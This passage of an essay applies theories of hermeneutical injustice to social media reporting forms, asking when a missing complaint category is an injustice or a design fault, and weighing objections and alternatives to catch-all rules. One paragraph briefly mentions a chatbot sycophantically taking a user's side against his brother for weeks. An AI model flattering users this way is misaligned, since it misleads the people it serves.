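Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University before the term "sexual harassment" was in use. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, describes how Wood's boss kept making sexual advances and deliberately brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers. Wood quit and applied for unemployment insurance. When she had to explain why she had left, she could only give "personal reasons", and the office rejected her claim.

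"Personal reasons" worked much like "other" on a reporting form. It was true, but it gave the office no grounds to pay her.

Falbo breaks Fricker's account down into three conditions:

1. The person can't make an important experience intelligible, either to herself or to others.
2. The people around her don't share the concepts that would make it intelligible.
3. They lack those concepts because her group has had less than a fair chance to shape the common stock. Fricker calls this hermeneutical marginalisation.

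Wood's case also meets the third condition, because women had little say in the law and politics that decided which reasons for leaving a job counted.

Fricker thought that even Wood couldn't fully understand the experience. Wood found it upsetting and demeaning, but sensed that these words didn't capture it. Later commentators have doubted this, because Wood went to a feminist group for help, which suggests that she had a fair idea of what was wrong. They have much less doubt that she couldn't explain it to the office. The women she met coined the term "sexual harassment" after comparing their experiences, and then pressed everyone else to use it.

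The man whose chatbot kept taking his side against his brother was in a slightly similar position. For three weeks he had no complaint, because he didn't know an agreeable answer could be a fault. AI researchers called the problem "sycophancy", but most users had presumably never heard the word used about software. If he had known the term, he might have noticed the problem sooner.

### When the institution doesn't use the concept

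Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, contrasts Wood with Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. A religious fanatic is stalking Joe, but not violently. Joe understands this perfectly well and could explain it to almost anyone except the police, who don't know what to do with his complaint. Fricker points out that their form has no suitable box for it.

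The woman who complained about the false tributes to her brother is much closer to Joe than to Wood. She can describe the problem in two sentences, and a moderator who reads them will understand. They both have the concepts they need, even though she has no category to choose and the moderator has no rule to apply.

*Speak No Evil* argues that the concept of sexual harassment can't have been implicit in the ideas Wood already had, because then she would merely have overlooked it. But people can understand the complaint "he pretends he knew my brother" using ideas they already have, even if a form has no category for it, so not every gap in a form is a gap in people's concepts.

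Medina (2013) offers a way round this in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*. He argues that it's a mistake to say a whole society lacks a concept, because gaps exist between particular people in particular settings, and one group may understand something that another doesn't. By extension, a moderator may personally understand the sister but be unable to make that understanding count at work. Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, similarly notes that the injustice can occur when some people know the crucial concept but those in power don't.

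Fricker also describes cases between Wood's and Joe's, in which a community has its own concepts but outsiders don't share them. Her example is the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. White Britons thought about immigration in terms of acceptance or rejection. The immigrants' children already thought of themselves as citizens, and their concern was whether other people would respect that status. A survey that asked only whether they felt accepted would have given them no way to report this concern.

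Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, calls this kind of independent understanding "hermeneutical dissent". Marshall (2021), in *Algorithmic Misogynoir in Content Moderation Practice*, may provide an example from social media. "Misogynoir" means hatred of Black women in particular. A menu that listed racism and sexism separately would make a Black woman report only half of her complaint. A single option for hate speech would probably serve her better, as long as the moderator knew what to look for.

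### Who is to blame for the gap?

Gaile Pohlhaus and Kristie Dotson both describe people who could learn a marginalised group's concepts but don't. Pohlhaus calls this "willful hermeneutical ignorance" in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012). People in a dominant position refuse to take up concepts that others have already worked out, and so they "continue to misunderstand and misinterpret the world" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *willful hermeneutical ignorance*).

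*A Cautionary Tale* (Dotson, 2012) defines an epistemic exclusion as something that reduces a person's ability to take part in a community of knowers. Dotson uses the term "contributory injustice" for cases where the dominant group keeps using its own prejudiced concepts although better ones are available, which prevents other people from contributing to the shared stock of concepts. Unlike Pohlhaus's term, which describes the ignorance, Dotson's describes what that ignorance does to the person who tried to explain.

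On either account, what the platform knew matters. When Twitter's form left out caste, campaigners already had a word for the problem and plenty of examples, but the omission could have been an oversight. It would be much harder to excuse after someone had explained the problem to the people responsible for the form. With false tributes, by contrast, nobody at a platform can have refused to learn about the problem before the first complaint arrived.

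Fricker and Medina disagree about whether individuals can commit hermeneutical injustice. Fricker thinks it is purely structural and has no individual perpetrator. In her reply to Medina, she accepts that people can listen badly and may wrong someone by doing so, but says they are responsible only for their own part. That seems right for a moderator who has 30 seconds and a decision tree. A manager who has read 600 similar complaints and decides not to change the guideline is responsible for more.

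Fricker distinguished an informant, who tells you something, from a mere source of information, such as a person whose wet coat shows that it's raining. Medina's more useful point for platforms is that someone can be an informant without being allowed to be an inquirer, who asks questions and proposes interpretations. Treating a person only as an informant can be unjust even if you believe everything they say.

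Most reporting forms treat people this way at best. The user supplies facts and the company interprets them. Even accurate software for grouping free-text reports doesn't change this, because the senders don't see the groups or help to name them. Twitter gave users a small part in the interpretation with its idea of letting them reject the rule it suggested, and Bluesky gave them another by consulting them on its guidelines.

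The two kinds of epistemic injustice can also reinforce each other. Fricker argues that if listeners don't believe a group, they don't take up its ideas either, and the gaps remain. Suppose a platform scores users on how often their reports turn out to be right, as one of PEN America's interviewees suspected Twitter did. A woman sends ten reports, eight of them about a harm that isn't on the list. Reviewers correctly find no violation in those eight, so her score is 20% at most, and her next report gets less attention. She has lost credibility, though this isn't strictly testimonial injustice because no prejudice is involved.

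### Can the wrong category crowd out the right one?

Falbo thinks the debate focuses too much on missing concepts. Sometimes everybody has the right concept, but another concept stops them from applying it.

Her main example is Brock Turner, a student swimmer at Stanford who sexually assaulted Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Everyone involved knew what a rapist was, and Miller knew what had happened to her. But Turner's father wrote to the judge about his son's talent and dedication, and a friend wrote that Turner was no "monster". People who imagined rapists as creepy strangers saw him as a "golden boy" and found it hard to think of him as a rapist too. The judge sentenced him to six months in jail, and he served three.

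Falbo calls this positive hermeneutical injustice because it comes from a distorting concept, whereas Wood's case is negative because a concept was missing. People can know a concept and still fail to apply it correctly, which Falbo compares to knowing what a fruit is but not realising that an avocado is one.

This account of misfiling seems promising, because filing a complaint under a neighbouring category often hides what it is about. In 2011, anyone at Facebook could have understood the complaint "I look awful in this photo", but users filed it as pornography. In the Oversight Board's 2024 case about explicit AI images, Meta even had a suitable rule, but the user reported the image as pornography and Meta closed the report unread.

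Neither example fits Falbo's account completely, though, because she is writing about oppressive concepts, which make an unfair arrangement look natural. "Pornography" became misleading in these cases because it was the nearest option on a form, which could happen without anyone being prejudiced about unflattering photos.

Software can produce the same pattern without any prejudice at all. In the earlier example of a classifier, the sister's complaint scored 2.0 for impersonation and came out with a probability of 77%. Suppose the platform adds a label for invented friendships, but has few examples to train on, so the complaint scores only 1.5 for it. Impersonation now gets 52% and the new label 32%. The right category is available, and the familiar one still wins. (At a threshold of 0.7 the complaint would at least go to a person.)

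Falbo's account fits better when a reviewer has a flattering picture of the person the complaint is about. A reviewer who watches a cheerful man chat to a woman on a beach may think "flirting" and so not think "harassment", even if the rules cover secret filming. "Flirting" was also one of the existing descriptions that failed to capture what Wood's boss was doing. Falbo accepts that the two kinds of injustice can occur together, and that a distorting image can help a gap persist.

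If she is right, adding a category will sometimes not be enough. After adding one, a platform could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same 400 complaints. One group would see blank profiles for the accused accounts, and the other would see profiles with family photos and volunteer work. If reviewers applied the new category to 60% of the complaints when the profiles were blank but only 40% when they weren't, more training on its definition probably wouldn't close the gap.

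In an example quoted on the notes page *contributory injustice*, Pohlhaus describes an employer who stretches an old category by treating maternity leave as a kind of disability leave. The women get their time off, but Pohlhaus thinks this mistakes the problem, and that the employer may have to give up some basic assumptions. A moderator who removes the false tributes as impersonation does something similar. The sister would probably be pleased, but the next family would still depend on getting a moderator willing to stretch the category again.

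### What "other" hides

Susan Leigh Star and Geoffrey Bowker, who studied classification in medicine, government and other institutions, argue in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that every category favours some point of view and silences another (passage reproduced in Dialogic's *Geoffrey C. Bowker and Susan Leigh Star*, 2010). They consider this inescapable, and therefore "not bad, but dangerous". On this view, a platform can choose which complaints will be awkward to make, but it can't avoid the ethical problem by writing a better list.

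Star and Bowker (2007) argue in *Enacting silence* that residual categories deserve ethical and political attention, and describe silences that form around the people in them. Star (2010) points out in *Residual Categories* that these categories can contain many different things. Someone might choose "none of the above" because their problem is shameful or because nobody has discovered it yet. An answer marked "incoherent" might come from a person with Alzheimer's disease, someone writing in a second language, or someone who is sick of surveys.

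Star also shows how a reasonable rule can hide important things. Australia and New Zealand's classification of occupations had 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and jobs went there if too few people did them. She notes that "Prime Minister" would be a residual category under such a rule.

Platforms could easily use a similar rule for harms. Take an invented platform with 40 million users, 40,000 of whom post in sign language, that adds a category once 1,000 people have reported the same problem in a year. A harm that affects 4 million users would get a category if 0.025% of them reported it. For the false subtitles on deaf people's videos, 2.5% of the deaf users would have to report the problem. The rule counts every report equally, but the smaller group has to report at 100 times the rate. Only about 3% of Bluesky's users reported anything in 2025. At that rate, about 1,200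 of the 40,000 deaf users would report something, and 1,000 of them would have to report the subtitles.

Star's main example is the early history of AIDS. Doctors first noticed a rare cancer in young gay men, and one early name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency". People who had caught it from blood transfusions, and health workers who had it, remained puzzling cases for several years. Most officials also took years to acknowledge publicly that bisexual men were infecting their wives and girlfriends. Doctors had a category for the illness, but its name left out many of the people who had it, so the case involved both a gap and a distorting concept.

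Star also imagines a lone teenager with that cancer in 1979. Being the only one, as far as you know, is different from being one of 20 million people, who can start a social movement.

Reporting forms keep people in the teenager's position. Wood found other women and compared experiences with them, but someone who presses "report" sends a private message to a company and never learns who else has sent one. Only the platform can see that 600 complaints are alike. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that a lack of infrastructure for inquiry can be a source of epistemic injustice if the harm falls mostly on marginalised groups. A platform could provide a little of that infrastructure by telling the sister that about 600 people had reported something similar, without naming them.

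### Injustice or design fault?

McGlynn says in *Epistemic Injustice* that an injustice must be unfair and undeserved as well as harmful. Many gaps in forms do harm only because nobody thought of the problem. Fricker similarly notes that Wood's boss also lacked the concept of sexual harassment. This was arguably bad for him, since he couldn't grasp what his own behaviour meant, but it did him no injustice because it worked to his advantage.

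The most important question about a missing category is therefore why it is missing. The gap looks like an injustice if the people affected had no fair chance to influence the list, and like a design fault if they had the same chance as everyone else and the problem was simply rare.

| Complaint | Who understood the problem | Probable reason for the gap | What kind of gap it is |
|---|---|---|---|
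| Wood's reason for leaving | At first, hardly anyone | Women had little say in which reasons counted | Injustice |
| An unflattering photo on Facebook | Nearly everyone | The designers hadn't thought of it | Design fault |
| Caste abuse, on Twitter's form | The people it affected | The company had given them little say | Probably an injustice |
| False subtitles on sign-language videos | Deaf users | A rule that counts reports | Injustice, if the platform knows what its rule does |
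| False tributes | Anyone who hears the story | The problem is new and rare | Design fault |

Joe is hard to place in a table like this because he is an educated, white, middle-class man, and Fricker admits that his marginalisation is "vanishingly minimal". Some philosophers would therefore drop the requirement that the victim belong to the marginalised group. Suppose the police had no category for non-violent stalking because most of its victims were women and nobody had listened to them. Joe would then suffer from an injustice first done to those women.

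A missing category can become worse than a design fault if the platform keeps receiving the same complaint and recording it as "no violation". This fits Dotson's idea of "epistemological resilience", which *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* describes as a system of knowledge resisting change despite evidence against it. The case for calling this an epistemic injustice is stronger if the complaints come from deaf users whom the platform has never consulted.

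Fricker's account probably never applies to the false tributes, because bereaved sisters aren't a marginalised group. The sister can still say, without a theory of knowledge, that a platform which understood her complaint and ignored it has treated her badly. Similarly, a shop that has heard about its broken step from six customers is at fault when the seventh falls, whoever the customers are.

### The case against acting on unlisted complaints

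Many complaints that fit no category don't warrant one. People report singers they dislike and opinions they disagree with. Fricker begins her 2016 paper by pointing out that ignorance is often harmless, and that nobody could function without leaving most things unknown. Her account covers only experiences that a person has a real interest in making others understand, so a user suffers no injustice when a platform fails to recognise how annoying they find a singer.

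Some complaints are attempts to silence people. Star mentions groups that "e-bomb" an organisation they oppose with bad ratings. The low score remains, but readers can't see the reason for it. If enough reports under "other" could bring a post down, such a campaign could easily use them.

Powerful people can also invent concepts. A restaurant chain could call honest bad reviews "reputational sabotage" and complain that the form has no option for it. The chain would superficially resemble Pohlhaus's marginalised groups, because it would have a concept that the platform refuses to use. Somebody still has to judge whether the concept describes a real wrong, and Falbo's "golden boy" example shows that a popular concept can make people's judgement worse.

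The second objection is that it's unfair to punish someone under a rule that didn't exist when they acted. The man with the false tributes could have read every guideline without finding one against inventing a friendship. This objection matters even outside a criminal court, because a suspension can cost someone their income.

This objection rules out less than it appears to. A platform can publish a rule in May, apply it from June to posts that are still up, and leave past conduct off people's records. The man would lose the posts but get no penalty. People can also tell that conduct is wrong before it has a name. Wood's boss, for example, could presumably have worked out that he shouldn't touch her.

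A third objection concerns a catch-all rule against "anything else that causes serious harm". Such a rule would let a moderator help the sister today, but it would also let any moderator remove almost anything, and users couldn't predict what would be removed. DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023) warns that uneven moderation, particularly of "grey zone" content, can worsen existing harms or create new ones. Grey zone content is legal and breaks no platform rule but comes from groups that the law otherwise treats as criminal.

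This is probably the strongest objection, because a catch-all would be most dangerous to some of the people it is supposed to help. A group with little influence over the list of harms probably also has little influence over how moderators understand "serious harm". Its members might get a few more complaints accepted but have many more of their own posts removed.

### Answering a complaint without punishing anyone

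All three objections are mainly about what happens to the person complained of. A platform could accept them and still record what the complainant said, tell her it has understood, and explain that no rule covers her complaint. Wood's case shows that this can matter a lot. She was asking for unemployment insurance, and the office could have believed her and paid it without penalising her boss.

Few complaints to platforms separate so clearly. The friend who reported the Instagram deepfake wanted the video gone, and a sympathetic letter would not have removed it. Joe needs somebody to stop the stalker. The sister's case falls in between. The platform could stop recommending the tributes to her family, or pass on a polite message from her, as Facebook did with unflattering photos. A public note saying that the family has never heard of this man would go further, and the man could fairly call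 it a punishment, especially if the family was wrong.

Even a private record of complaints could affect the accused user. If a moderator sees three unproven complaints on his account when a fourth arrives, the fourth will look more convincing. The platform could file complaints by type of conduct and keep them out of his history and any count towards suspension. It would still need to link them to accounts for a while, to tell 600 complaints about one user from 600 about many.

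Answering people also takes time. At five minutes each, replying to the 5,500 people in the hypothetical "other" pile would take about 460 hours. Writing one reply for each group of similar complaints would be much quicker, but someone with a very unusual problem might get an answer to a different problem.

The reply could also become a substitute for action, as could a text box that nobody reads. One person who spoke to PEN America kept reporting abuse because not reporting felt even worse, but compared reporting to "shouting into a void". A kind automatic message might make reporting more pleasant but leave the list of categories unchanged.

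To prevent this, the platform could tell the sister that it has recorded her complaint as "invented relationship with a dead person", ask whether that description is right, and promise that policy staff will review all such complaints in March and publish their decision. Asking her would give her a small part in the interpretation, as Medina wants. The staff could still decide that the harm was too rare or too hard to prove, and she could still disagree.
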